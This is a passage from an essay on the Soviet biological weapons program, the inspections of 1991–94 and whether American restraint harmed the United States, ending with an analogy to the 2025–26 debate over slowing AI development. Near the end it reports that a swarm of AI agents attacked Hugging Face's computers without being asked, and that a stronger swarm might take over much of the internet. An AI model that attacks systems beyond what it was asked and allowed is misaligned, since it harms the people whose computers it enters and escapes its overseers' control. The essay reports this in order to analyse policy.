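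They also struggled to convince others. Academic critics had attacked the charges about Sverdlovsk and yellow rain, and political leaders did not want to accuse Moscow without being very sure. Davis also heard the objection that the Americans had dropped biological weapons because they didn't work, so the Russians would hardly bother with them. He thought this was quite wrong, but it was close to what Nixon's advisers had argued in 1969, and it made the Soviet program harder to believe in.

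Pasechnik changed this because he could say what particular institutes did, and analysts could compare his answers with the intelligence they already had. The fullest account of the inspections that followed is Kelly (2002), *The Trilateral Agreement*, by David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part in all of them. He writes that only Pasechnik's defection made the intelligence credible enough to reach presidents and prime ministers.

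### The private protests of 1990

The British quickly shared the news with Washington, but President Bush did not raise it when he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta in early December 1989. The Berlin Wall had fallen three weeks before, and the two men needed to discuss the future of Germany.

Soviet officials realized what Pasechnik could reveal and began preparing for questions. According to the Central Committee papers that Hoffman published, the Foreign Ministry sent fifteen people a slightly more open draft resolution on January 5, 1990. It proposed exchanging some information with the Americans and telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected on January 10, insisting that there had been no accident at the military compound and that an exchange would contradict every earlier Soviet statement. The next day a deputy foreign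 minister withdrew the passage as "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

Davis says that by April Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had authorized a formal protest. Their ambassadors delivered it in Moscow on May 14, telling the first deputy foreign minister that they knew of a large secret program. At Gorbachev's request, Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the defense industry, sent him a written explanation the next day. Hoffman finds the explanation highly selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to the world. But other party papers show that Gorbachev knew the program was illegal, so Zaikov can't have deceived him about everything.

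Two days later Secretary of State James Baker and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, drove to see the monastery at Zagorsk with only their interpreters in the car. On the way Baker handed Shevardnadze a short paper on what the United States knew. Shevardnadze replied that he didn't think it could be so, but would check. The Soviet military's virology center, which according to the U.S. State Department (2025) had worked on turning viruses into weapons, was also in Zagorsk.

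Bush spoke privately to Gorbachev about the program at Camp David on June 2, and in July Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper. Officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft the reply. On August 1 Shevardnadze told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs he alluded to an unpleasant story that he did not intend to tell, and added that lying is always unproductive.

The two governments had several reasons to keep all this quiet. They needed Gorbachev's cooperation over Germany, and his hold on power was weakening. An open accusation would have helped his opponents in the army and the party, and given American senators grounds to oppose other arms agreements with Moscow. The public charges of the 1980s were also a discouraging precedent, since they had led to years of argument over whether tainted meat caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and whether "yellow rain" was bee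 droppings, but to no inspections. Pasechnik's name did not appear in the British press until The Spectator (1993) printed it that January, more than three years after he arrived.

Private pressure worked better. In 1990 Gorbachev invited the Americans and the British to visit Biopreparat's facilities, which Kelly thinks could not conceivably have happened earlier. But secrecy also made lying easier. Shevardnadze could deny everything to Baker without any foreign newspaper or parliament holding him to it, and the work went on.

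### Inside the laboratories in January 1991

Before the visits began, the two sides had to agree on which sites the team would see, how long it would stay, and what rules would apply to photographs and vaccinations. Kelly complains that these long negotiations gave the Soviets time to clean up and prepare cover stories. By late 1990 the Soviets were also asking for return visits, which Gorbachev had not mentioned in his invitation.

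The team spent two weeks in January 1991 at four institutes that Pasechnik knew well: his own in Leningrad, two south of Moscow at Chekhov and Obolensk, and one at Koltsovo in Siberia. According to Davis, the hosts used up much of the schedule with speeches, banned video cameras and took any photographs themselves. The Chekhov institute was supposedly a civilian center for immunology, but Davis saw guns on the wall of its guardroom.

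At Obolensk the hosts kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers, claiming that quarantine rules required it. Davis's group reached one large steel chamber, where the hosts said the light was broken. A colleague handed Davis a pocket torch, and a Soviet official grabbed it and would not let go until Davis protested, through an interpreter, that Gorbachev had approved the visit. The inside of the chamber's door was heavily dented, which Davis took as evidence of weapons tests. The hosts said the door had not fitted and the workmen had used a hammer.

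The most serious incident happened at Koltsovo, where technical staff admitted that they were doing research on smallpox and senior officials then contradicted them. Davis's group waited for about an hour while their hosts telephoned around the site, apparently to find out what to say. The Soviet Union was supposed to keep its smallpox virus at a laboratory in Moscow, by arrangement with the World Health Organization. In Leningrad the staff passed off test chambers as equipment for agricultural projects.

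A government could explain away any one of these things as defensive research. The visits were convincing because what the team saw matched what Pasechnik had described, and because the official explanations were poor. But Kelly concedes that the visits never produced a "smoking gun". The team's reports remain classified, so the public account depends largely on people such as Kelly and Davis, who worked for one of the governments making the accusation.

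### The Soviet visit to America

In December 1991, during the last weeks of the Soviet Union, a Soviet team visited four sites it had chosen in the United States: Dugway, Fort Detrick, the former weapons plant at Pine Bluff, and a Pennsylvania company that made vaccines for the military. At Pine Bluff the visitors saw dilapidated storage bunkers and derelict lines for filling weapons. Fort Detrick contained partly dismantled test chambers and some small-scale production equipment. The outdoor test grids at Dugway still worked, and Kelly notes that they had been used for defensive work during the Gulf War of 1990–91.

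The visitors claimed to have found a mothballed weapons capability, which Kelly calls an obvious attempt to match the Western charges against Moscow. He is probably right, though the Soviet visitors of 1972 had also left dissatisfied, and an empty weapons plant looks much like one kept in reserve. But the United States had left the equipment at Pine Bluff to decay for two decades, whereas the Soviet Union kept its reserve factories ready for use.

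### What Alibek added

Ken Alibek had taken part in both sets of visits on the Soviet side. In 1992 he resigned after seventeen years in Biopreparat and left for the United States with his family. In his book *Biohazard*, he claims to have given American officials their first comprehensive picture of the program.

Unlike Pasechnik, Alibek could see how the institutes fitted together. *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001) reports that he confirmed what Pasechnik had revealed. For the inspectors, the disputed figures in his account mattered less than his knowledge of the cover-up. He had been one of their hosts, and Kelly says he could confirm that the Soviet side had deceived the Western team, both during the visits of January 1991 and before them.

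Alibek also wrote that the danger from the Soviet weapons had sharply diminished and that Russia's stockpile no longer existed. These claims deserve some weight because he had an incentive to keep his American readers afraid of Russia. But he may not have known what the military institutes were still doing.

### Yeltsin's admission

On April 11, 1992, Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons program and ordered an end to offensive work. Kelly thinks the visits and the diplomatic pressure encouraged him. The admission was also fairly easy to make, since he wanted Western help and was blaming a government that no longer existed.

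| Event | Date | Time since the treaty came into force |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk | April 1979 | 4 years |
| Public American accusation | January 1984 | Nearly 9 years |
| Pasechnik's defection | October 1989 | 14½ years |
| First visits to Biopreparat | January 1991 | Nearly 16 years |
| Yeltsin's decree | April 1992 | 17 years |

Confirmation therefore took fourteen and a half years for the two governments that had a credible witness in 1989, and seventeen for everyone else, who had to wait until Yeltsin confirmed the program. Chance played a large part, since the witness had never before been allowed to travel and the British could do nothing to hurry his defection, and the treaty's complaint procedure played none.

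Confirmation largely ended the argument in the West over whether the program had existed, but it did not lead to any penalty. Neither the United States nor Britain took the matter to the Security Council, where Russia had inherited the Soviet veto, and neither wanted to punish a new government it hoped to support. Instead, they tried to make sure Yeltsin's subordinates obeyed him.

### The Trilateral Statement and the visits of 1993–94

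On August 22, 1992, after a defector had supplied further information, the American and British governments protested to Russia about work at Pasechnik's old institute. Officials from the three countries met in Moscow and on September 14 issued a joint declaration, usually called the Trilateral Statement. Russia affirmed that it had stopped offensive research, dismantled its weapons production lines and closed its test sites. It agreed to let the others visit any nonmilitary biological site at any time, as long as they respected commercial secrets. Working groups would deal with such matters as military sites, joint work on defense and converting factories to civilian use.

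Yeltsin also ordered a commission of Russian academics to investigate the institute in Leningrad, which had been renamed St. Petersburg. The commission met for four days that November, with American and British observers. Kelly reports that the observers asked the questions while the commission's members looked on. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, and the observers went home deeply frustrated.

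Western teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994: a veterinary virology institute at Pokrov, plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk, and, for the second time, Obolensk. The Russians defined a site by its legal boundaries, so at Berdsk and Omutninsk the visitors could not properly explore the suspicious organizations next door, which they could enter only by giving up visits elsewhere. Even so, at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk they found hardened buildings for large-scale production, test chambers and space for filling weapons, all evidence of work since 1975.

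Including the 1991 visits, the teams saw seven of the Soviet program's 40 to 50 sites, none of which belonged to the Ministry of Defense. Kelly considers Biopreparat peripheral to the program, providing expertise and a respectable appearance while the military did the rest.

### Why the process failed

Kelly puts much of the blame on reciprocity. Washington and London wanted to investigate one country's violation, but Moscow insisted on an exchange of visits between equals. Russia had far more suspicious sites than the other two combined, so an equal number of visits each way favored it. It could also use its own visits to make counteraccusations. Kelly thinks tougher negotiation might have prevented this, though he admits that reciprocity at least kept the process going.

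The exchange was especially hard on American companies. In February 1994 Russian inspectors visited two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, which worried so much about its secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let them in. One site was at Vigo, Indiana, where the government had built an anthrax plant during the Second World War. The inspectors found dilapidated equipment from the 1940s, left in place because removing it was expensive. In March another Russian team visited a British firm in Liverpool that had packaged anthrax vaccine for troops in the Gulf War, and the firm met their requests without much trouble.

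The Russian government had its facilities ready for visits at short notice, while Pfizer, an innocent private American company, had to improvise. Pfizer's anger spread through the American drug industry, and Kelly lists that anger among the causes of the American decision in 2001 to reject inspections under the BWC.

At a meeting in London in April 1994, the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their old weapons programs, and Russia gave nothing in return. Its presentation in Moscow that October fell well short of what the Americans and British had expected. Kelly regards a full account of the past, even a confidential one, as essential, because inspectors who do not know what a program contained cannot tell whether it has gone. New rules limited visits to two days and required the parties to agree on each visit's objectives beforehand.

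The talks then became disputes about sites in other countries and sites that had closed before 1975. Washington was responsible for the last failure, because it did not answer a letter that Russia's foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, sent his American counterpart in April 1996. By then senior officials in both countries had turned from biological weapons to other business that looked easier to settle. Russia also had little to gain from continuing, because the parts of the agreement that would have helped it, such as converting factories and sharing technology, had never started.

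The process confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites he knew, and Kelly thinks it influenced Yeltsin's decision to drop the Soviet reservation to the Geneva Protocol. Obolensk destroyed some of its equipment, and Berdsk and Omutninsk switched to other work. Kelly is unsure how much of this the visits caused, since Russia's economic collapse would have forced changes anyway.

### Dismantling a factory and paying the scientists

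The trilateral talks never found a way to deal with sites outside Russia, but the Americans did so by going directly to the new governments. Kazakhstan had inherited the plant at Stepnogorsk, which Hoffman says was ready to make tons of anthrax on Moscow's orders. The Kazakh government let American specialists in and accepted money to dismantle the plant from the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, a Defense Department program that pays to secure or destroy former Soviet weapons and the factories that made them. In Russia, the people who had run the biological weapons program still ran many of its buildings, but Kazakhstan had no army officers or institute directors with a stake in keeping Stepnogorsk, and it wanted good relations with Washington.

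Western governments also feared that some of the thousands of scientists who had suddenly lost their income would sell their dangerous knowledge to countries that wanted weapons. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, founded to prevent this, gave weapons scientists civilian work. It's hard to say how much good it did, because no one knows what those scientists would have done without it.

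Kelly supported such projects but pointed out that many of the directors who had led the illegal work still held their posts. A grant to one of their institutes might move the staff to peaceful research, or it might keep an experienced weapons team together for future use. The donors also could not learn enough from these projects to certify that Russia was complying.

In April 2002, the Bush administration declined to certify Russia's compliance with the BWC, which hampered the threat reduction program (Rissanen 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*). The refusal was honest, given what the visits had and had not shown. But because the Americans suspected that Russia still had biological weapons, they held up money for dismantling them in the country where they most needed to spend it.

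### Russia's position today

In January 1993 a Russian deputy foreign minister called the program "one of the best guarded secrets of the old Soviet Union", The Spectator reported. But Zilinskas writes that since Vladimir Putin became president, Russian officials have claimed that the work was strictly defensive and broke no law. The military institutes and Russia's institutes for the study of plague remain closed to outsiders. Putin has spoken of developing new weapons based on "genetics". In 2016 Zilinskas considered a revived offensive program a possibility that deserved watching.

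In its April 2025 compliance report, apparently the latest, which covers 2024, the U.S. State Department judges that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program, in violation of Articles I and II of the BWC. It says Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program and can produce and use biological weapons for a range of military purposes. It is equally firm that North Korea has an offensive program, and it expresses concern about China and Iran without accusing either of having weapons today.

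The published evidence does not fully support the department's finding on Russia. The department cites expensive renovations at the virology institute in Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk) and notes that Russia has never declared any of its military biological sites. A government might renovate a virology institute for defensive reasons, and the department keeps the rest of its evidence secret. The yellow rain case is a reason not to take such a finding entirely on trust. But the American charge of 1984 was correct, and the University of Maryland's summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history says that Washington and London have never had clear evidence that the program closed.

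Iraq is the best reason for caution. In 2002 Kelly compared Iraq and Russia and thought it "remotely possible" that both had truly ended their programs, although neither would account for its past. Iraq had in fact ended its program, but it was under inspection and sanctions at the time. Russia has faced no inspection of its military sites and can build what it likes there with little risk that foreigners will see it.

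Moscow still responds by accusing the United States. In Kommersant's 2026 report *Russia Received No Answers From the U.S. and Ukraine on Biolaboratories*, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complains that neither country has answered Russia's questions about laboratories in Ukraine. The newspaper adds that in June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing American director of national intelligence, released material describing about 40 American laboratories there that had studied dangerous microbes. Such research can be peaceful, and in March 2022 the United Nations had no information that either the United States or Ukraine was violating the treaty.

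The American report on 2024 lists new sanctions against three Russian government bodies and four companies, and it lists no talks with Russia on the subject.

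## Was the United States harmed?

The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons against the United States or American troops, but its cheating still harmed the United States. For years Americans did not know how large the threat was, and later the United States paid to keep former Soviet scientists from working for countries such as Iran. Whether giving up its own weapons left the United States worse off is a separate question, and the answer depends on what one thinks would have happened if it had kept them.

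### Two baselines

The United States clearly lost compared with a world in which both countries kept to the BWC, as they had agreed to do, because it disarmed and Moscow did not. The loss is much less obvious compared with a world in which both countries stayed armed, as they had been before 1969.

The first comparison measures how much harm the Soviet Union did by cheating. The second is the better test of Nixon's decision, because he controlled the American program but not the Soviet one. The Soviet Union would probably have expanded its program whether or not the United States kept its arsenal, so keeping it would not have led both sides to comply.

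Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance of war between the two countries over the whole period. In such a war, the chance that Soviet leaders would use biological weapons is 10 percent if the United States has none and 5 percent if it can answer in kind. The overall chance of an attack is then 1 percent without an American arsenal and 0.5 percent with one. If an attack would cause the United States a loss of 1,000 units, the expected losses are 10 and 5 units. Maintaining an American arsenal costs 3 units. The spread of biological weapons to other countries causes a loss of 6 units if both powers openly keep them, and 2 units if the only source is knowledge leaking from a secret Soviet program.

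| History | Expected loss from attack | American arsenal | Spread to other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United States complies, Soviet Union cheats | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Both stay armed | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 |

The same events are a loss of 12 against the first baseline and a gain of 2 against the second.

That gain is fragile because it depends on how well American biological weapons would have deterred an attack. Staying armed costs the United States 9 before counting the risk of attack, so it is the better choice only if the expected loss from attack falls below 3. The American threat would have to cut the chance of an attack from 1 percent to less than 0.3 percent. Someone who thinks in-kind deterrence was that powerful can accept the same facts about what each side built and still conclude that restraint harmed the country.

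On these numbers, the United States does better without biological weapons even when the Soviet Union has them. Nixon's advisers believed something like this, though they never put figures on it. The numbers therefore don't fit the prisoner's dilemma, which writers on arms control often use to describe such situations. In that game, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, and the side that cooperates alone comes out worst.

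### The costs of the Soviet violation

The real costs and benefits can go through the same two comparisons.

| Item | Compared with both complying | Compared with both staying armed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to Soviet weapons | Loss | Loss only if an American arsenal would have discouraged their use |
| Weak defenses | Loss | Little difference |
| Distrust of treaties | Loss | Loss |
| Aid to former Soviet institutes | Loss | Little difference |
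| Weapons expertise for sale | Loss | Little difference |
| Cost of an American arsenal | No difference | Gain |
| Other states' reasons to copy the weapon | Little difference | Gain of unknown size |

Most of the losses come from the Soviet program, and an American arsenal would not have prevented them. The clearest case is the money that the United States later spent on Soviet institutes. According to *Biological Weapons* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, the government allocated about $20 million to research projects with these institutes from 1994 through 1999 and planned to spend about $220 million more by 2004. Adjusted for inflation, the total is less than two years of spending on the American biological program at its 1969 level. The total could grow, though, because the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) reports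 that the agencies had learned by then that finishing the work might take a long-term commitment.

The danger that the money was meant to reduce is harder to measure. An official of the Moscow science center told GAO that there might be 5,000 senior scientists whose knowledge posed a serious risk, and another 10,000 people with useful skills. State and Defense Department officials said that Iran and other countries had been trying harder since 1997 to obtain expertise and materials from the institutes, and that American programs had kept such countries away from the scientists at more than 15 institutes. These officials were defending their own budget, and a claim about offers that scientists turned down is hard to check. By then the grants had reached about 745 senior weapons scientists, roughly one-seventh of the estimated 5,000.

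The United States would have faced this problem even if it had kept its anthrax stockpile in Arkansas. The Soviet economy would still have collapsed, and an American program of similar size would have increased the number of retired weapons scientists in the world.

Distrust of treaties is different because it is a loss against both baselines. If both countries had stayed armed, there would have been no biological treaty for the Soviet Union to break. The effects were uneven. The Senate still approved the chemical weapons treaty in April 1997, five years after Yeltsin's admission. The Soviet program is partly to blame for the American rejection of the biological inspection protocol in 2001, but Washington also had other reasons.

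### Biodefense after 1969

The United States was vulnerable to biological attack before it gave up its weapons, even after 26 years of an offensive program. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported in *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), prepared for the meeting at which Wheeler made his case, that the country had no system for detecting a biological attack and none in prospect. Doctors had no effective way to protect people in advance against a large attack, or against one that used several agents. The group knew of no nation that had solved these problems.

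Funding was also already falling. The Pentagon had cut spending on biological research from a peak of $39 million in fiscal year 1964 to about $30 million by 1969, and Laird's 1970 plan reduced it to $10 million.

Congress also restricted the transport of agents and open-air testing in laws of 1969 and 1970, according to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). The restrictions were a reasonable precaution after the accident at Dugway, but they probably made it harder to test detectors under realistic conditions.

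People who think restraint left the country exposed often add that American scientists did not know what to defend against, which is partly true. Zilinskas lists nine agents that the Soviet Union had turned into weapons before its program expanded in the 1970s. The United States had made weapons from six of them, including anthrax and tularemia, so its scientists already knew about those. It had not made weapons from the other three, which were plague, typhus and smallpox.

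The United States was most vulnerable to smallpox. American doctors stopped routinely vaccinating children against it in 1972, because the disease had disappeared from the country and the vaccine sometimes caused serious harm. By the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was still working on smallpox as a weapon, a growing share of Americans had no immunity to it. The government might have kept a larger reserve of vaccine if it had known about the Soviet work. But Pasechnik described that work in 1989, and the government still had only about 15 million doses in 2001, so ignorance explains less of the neglect than one might expect.

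Soviet scientists were also trying to make altered strains that might have defeated drugs that American doctors relied on. Few if any of these strains reached the Soviet stockpile, so the danger in the 1980s was smaller than it would have become if the Soviet Union had lasted another ten or twenty years.

Spending rose under Reagan, and much faster in the 1990s. GAO puts government-wide spending on biological defense at about $1.4 billion for fiscal year 1999. Adjusted for inflation, that is about thirty times Laird's $10 million, although it also covered emergency preparedness and other work that his figure did not. The increase came more from concern that hostile countries or terrorists might use biological weapons than from any new judgment about Moscow.

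Defensive work has risks of its own. In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, and five people died, the only known deaths from an anthrax attack on American soil. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) re-examined Nixon's decision and its unintended consequences in light of those attacks. The FBI later concluded that the spores came from the Army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick and blamed a scientist there, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel found in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the five victims were killed by material from an American biodefense program.

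Still, defense was the cheapest way to reduce the danger, and it would have helped in every version of the history. Suppose the United States in the invented example had stayed unarmed but spent 2 units on vaccines and detectors that halved the damage from an attack. Its total loss would have fallen from 12 to 9, compared with 14 if both countries had stayed armed. Defensive research can also be useful in peacetime. According to Zilinskas, an animal vaccine developed by Soviet military scientists helped cut the number of livestock dying of anthrax from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960.

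### What the United States gained

The renunciation saved the United States little money. By the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's figures, the whole American program cost $36.4 million in 1969, when the Pentagon was spending around $80 billion. Assuming the program would otherwise have stayed the same size and Laird's $10 million a year covered everything that remained, the saving through 1991 was somewhat under $600 million at 1969 prices. Trying to keep up with the Soviet program would have cost far more, since Biopreparat alone had about 30,000 people on weapons work.

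Some of Nixon's advisers had in mind a larger possible gain, that fewer countries would want what Issues in Science and Technology calls a "poor man's atomic bomb". Because the Soviet arsenal was secret, it gave other countries no example to follow, as an open American one would have.

Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison, because both powers kept them and no treaty banned possessing them until the 1990s. Iraq, Libya and Syria all acquired them before then, and Iraq used them on a large scale against Iran and its own Kurdish population. No government is known to have made a comparable attack with biological weapons since 1945. Part of the reason is that gas works within minutes and a general can see the result. The ban also did not stop South Africa, which joined the BWC in 1975 and ran a secret program in the 1980s, or Iraq, which signed the treaty before it built its biological weapons.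 The comparison suggests that the ban did some good but cannot show how much.

### What the Soviet Union paid

The known dead of the Soviet program were Soviet citizens. At least 66 people died in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Zilinskas describes an earlier accident at the Aral Sea test range, where smallpox virus drifted from an open-air test to a research ship and infected a scientist. The infection spread to 11 others, 5 of whom died. He dates the accident to 1972, while other accounts give 1971 and 3 deaths. Alibek describes a researcher at Koltsovo who died in 1988 after accidentally infecting himself with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. In the 1930s, the program had also killed Abram Berlin and the two people he infected. Because the program was secret, there were probably other deaths that outsiders have not heard of.

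Those who stayed healthy suffered in other ways. Scientists who handled dangerous microbes were vaccinated against several diseases at once, with harsh side effects. Smithson writes that managers pushed them to work long hours and kept urging them to outdo America. No one can know what they could have done for Soviet medicine instead.

None of this made Americans safer, except to the extent that the Soviet Union would otherwise have spent the money on more effective weapons. But it does count against the idea that the Soviet Union gained by cheating at the expense of the United States, which complied.

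### Would an American arsenal have deterred the Soviet one?

An American arsenal might have kept the Soviet Union from building biological weapons or from using them.

There is little reason to think that continuing the American program would have prevented the Soviet buildup, since it had not held the Soviet program back before 1969. Zilinskas quotes interviews with former Soviet planners, who said that most new Soviet systems were a reaction to something the Americans had done. An American move into genetic engineering for weapons might therefore have spurred the Soviet program.

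The history of chemical weapons supports the same conclusion. Nixon kept the American chemical stockpile, and this evidently did not discourage the Soviet Union from continuing to build its own. In 1969 the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group judged that the Warsaw Pact could wage chemical war in Europe better than NATO could. The group had good indications that Soviet plans for a general nuclear war called for about a third of the warheads on short-range missiles and rockets to carry chemicals.

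There is a stronger case that American biological weapons would have deterred the Soviet Union from using its own. The same agencies believed that the Soviet Union would not start using gas in a conventional war against an opponent who could reply in kind. If they were right, the same may be true of biological weapons. Wheeler's worry about having only nuclear weapons to threaten with applies best to a limited attack. If a few thousand soldiers at a port in Germany had fallen ill, a threat to reply in kind would have been more believable than a nuclear threat.

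But the arsenal that Wheeler wanted to keep could hardly have carried out such a threat. According to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, it included eight aircraft spray devices and no missiles that could deliver biological agents. The Army had approved a biological warhead for one short-range missile but had not produced it in quantity. The United States kept no large stock of dry agent. Wheeler's figure of $7 million a year equals the cost of replacing decayed stocks and running the pilot plant. It was low partly because it left out building the weapons that a serious deterrent would have needed.

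The Soviet side was also better protected. The agencies reported that Soviet and other Warsaw Pact forces had masks and sealed shelters that could let them keep fighting after a biological attack, and that the Soviet government had worked for years to make its population less vulnerable. NATO was poorly prepared, so it would have fared worse if both sides had used biological weapons. Masks, vaccines and detectors for NATO troops would have done more to counter a Soviet attack than a larger stock of anthrax.

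The Soviet Union's threat to retaliate with biological weapons does not seem to have deterred Japan much. Zilinskas reports that in the late 1930s a Japanese army unit sent teams to the Soviet border to contaminate water sources, although the Soviet Union had a biological program and Voroshilov had made the threat publicly. A 1941 Japanese plan for attacking the Soviet Union, never carried out, included spreading plague with infected fleas. Much of this evidence comes from Soviet interrogations of prisoners, and border sabotage is far less serious than a major attack.

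The other episode is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and the United States had no biological weapons to retaliate with. President Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter that Iraq would face terrible consequences if it used chemical or biological weapons, and Iraq used neither. This supports the view that a country can deter biological attack without having biological weapons, but does not prove it. Bush gave the same warning in the letter about destroying Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraqi troops set them on fire anyway.

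Soviet leaders built large stocks of both chemical and biological weapons and used neither against NATO, although the United States could have retaliated in kind only against a chemical attack. In both cases, the United States had nuclear weapons and the two sides never went to war. Either fact would be enough to explain Soviet restraint without an American biological arsenal.

### Harm done and risk run

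Some of the damage actually happened. The United States spent money on former Soviet institutes, and suspicion of treaties made the BWC harder to strengthen. The country also faced two risks. One was a Soviet attack, which never came. The other was that an unemployed scientist would help another government build a weapon, which may have happened without coming to light.

The best argument that restraint harmed the United States is that it may have left the country in more danger of attack. A homeowner who goes without insurance for 17 years may have been foolish even if he never has a fire. Americans and their European allies lived with the possibility that a war would bring diseases they were not prepared for, and their governments had not knowingly accepted that risk in exchange for anything. An attack would have been so terrible that if the threat of American biological weapons would have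 made one even slightly less likely, that would have been worth something.

On the other hand, the risk would have materialized only if war broke out, Soviet leaders chose to use disease along with their other weapons, and an American biological threat would have stopped them when thousands of nuclear warheads had not. Even then, the disease would have added to the damage of a war that was probably already nuclear or close to it. The United States was mostly out of range. Keeping the arsenal would also have put at risk a ban that did at least something to discourage other countries.

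The second argument is stronger on whether Nixon should have kept the weapons. The United States was worse off than it would have been if Moscow had kept its word, but probably no worse off than if both countries had stayed armed, and quite possibly better off. But the argument does little to excuse the weakness of American defenses. Nixon's successors could have started paying for better ones without knowing about Biopreparat, because the agencies had told the White House in November 1969 that the country could not detect an attack.

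## The same argument about AI: should one side hold back first?

A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems, and Chinese companies are trying to catch up. During 2025 and 2026, officials, executives and employees argued over whether to slow this work down, and whether anyone should do so before the others agreed. Nixon's advisers could give up anthrax first because they thought it was nearly useless. Hardly anyone in the AI dispute thinks AI is nearly useless, so even most of those who want to slow down are wary of doing it alone.

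### Why Washington refused to slow down

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that came close to the best American ones, at what it claimed was a much lower cost. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" and wanted American industry "laser-focused" on winning, according to Turkel's *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*. That July his administration called its national AI plan "Winning the Race". In May, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat had asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and Americans might end up subject to Chinese AI.

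The argument assumes that advanced AI will bring great military and economic power, and that China will not stop if America does. It often also assumes that AI systems will soon do much of the work of building better ones, so a small lead could grow quickly. Critics of the BWC in the 1980s feared that it would let the Soviet Union get ahead in one kind of weapon, whereas in the AI version, a country that falls behind once may never catch up.

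The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how this became policy. In 2021 and 2022 American officials worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, but they came to focus on China, and in October 2022 the government imposed sweeping export controls. Since then it has tried both to reach the most powerful AI first and to hold China back. The article's objection is that officials never specified what advantages the winner would gain.

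Trump had not changed his mind by late 2026. He answered that September's calls for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" what he calls super intelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

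The argument depends heavily on how close the rival is. A country two years ahead could stop for six months and still lead, while a country two months ahead could not. Trump is confident that the United States is ahead, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research center, thinks this gives Trump more leeway to talk to China (quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). That confidence also makes it harder to claim that the United States cannot risk any delay.

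Anthropic, the company that has argued most publicly for slowing down, accepts much of the government's case. In a paper on two possible futures for 2028, it says that democracies must lead in AI, that they have a substantial lead in compute (the chips and electricity used to train and run AI systems), and that they mainly need to avoid squandering it.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had earlier promised to hold back on its own. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it committed to stop training more capable systems if it did not yet have the safeguards they required, except in extreme circumstances.

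Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The policy still calls for added safeguards as models reach certain levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

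This is the government's argument about China applied to other companies, and it may well be right. But Anthropic made the promise when the systems it worried about were still some way off, and weakened it as they came closer and competition got harder. Other companies therefore have some reason to doubt that such a promise will last, even when the company making it is sincere.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

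In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The number later passed 1,300, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

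They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing down, so that the world could do so if it needed to, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller company, wanted the laboratories to begin designing the means themselves before the government got involved.

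Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. First, AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had, without being asked, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over much of the internet.

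He had opposed earlier calls for a pause because he didn't see how anyone would use the time. The systems of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he argued, researchers could learn a great deal from existing systems, and an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps:

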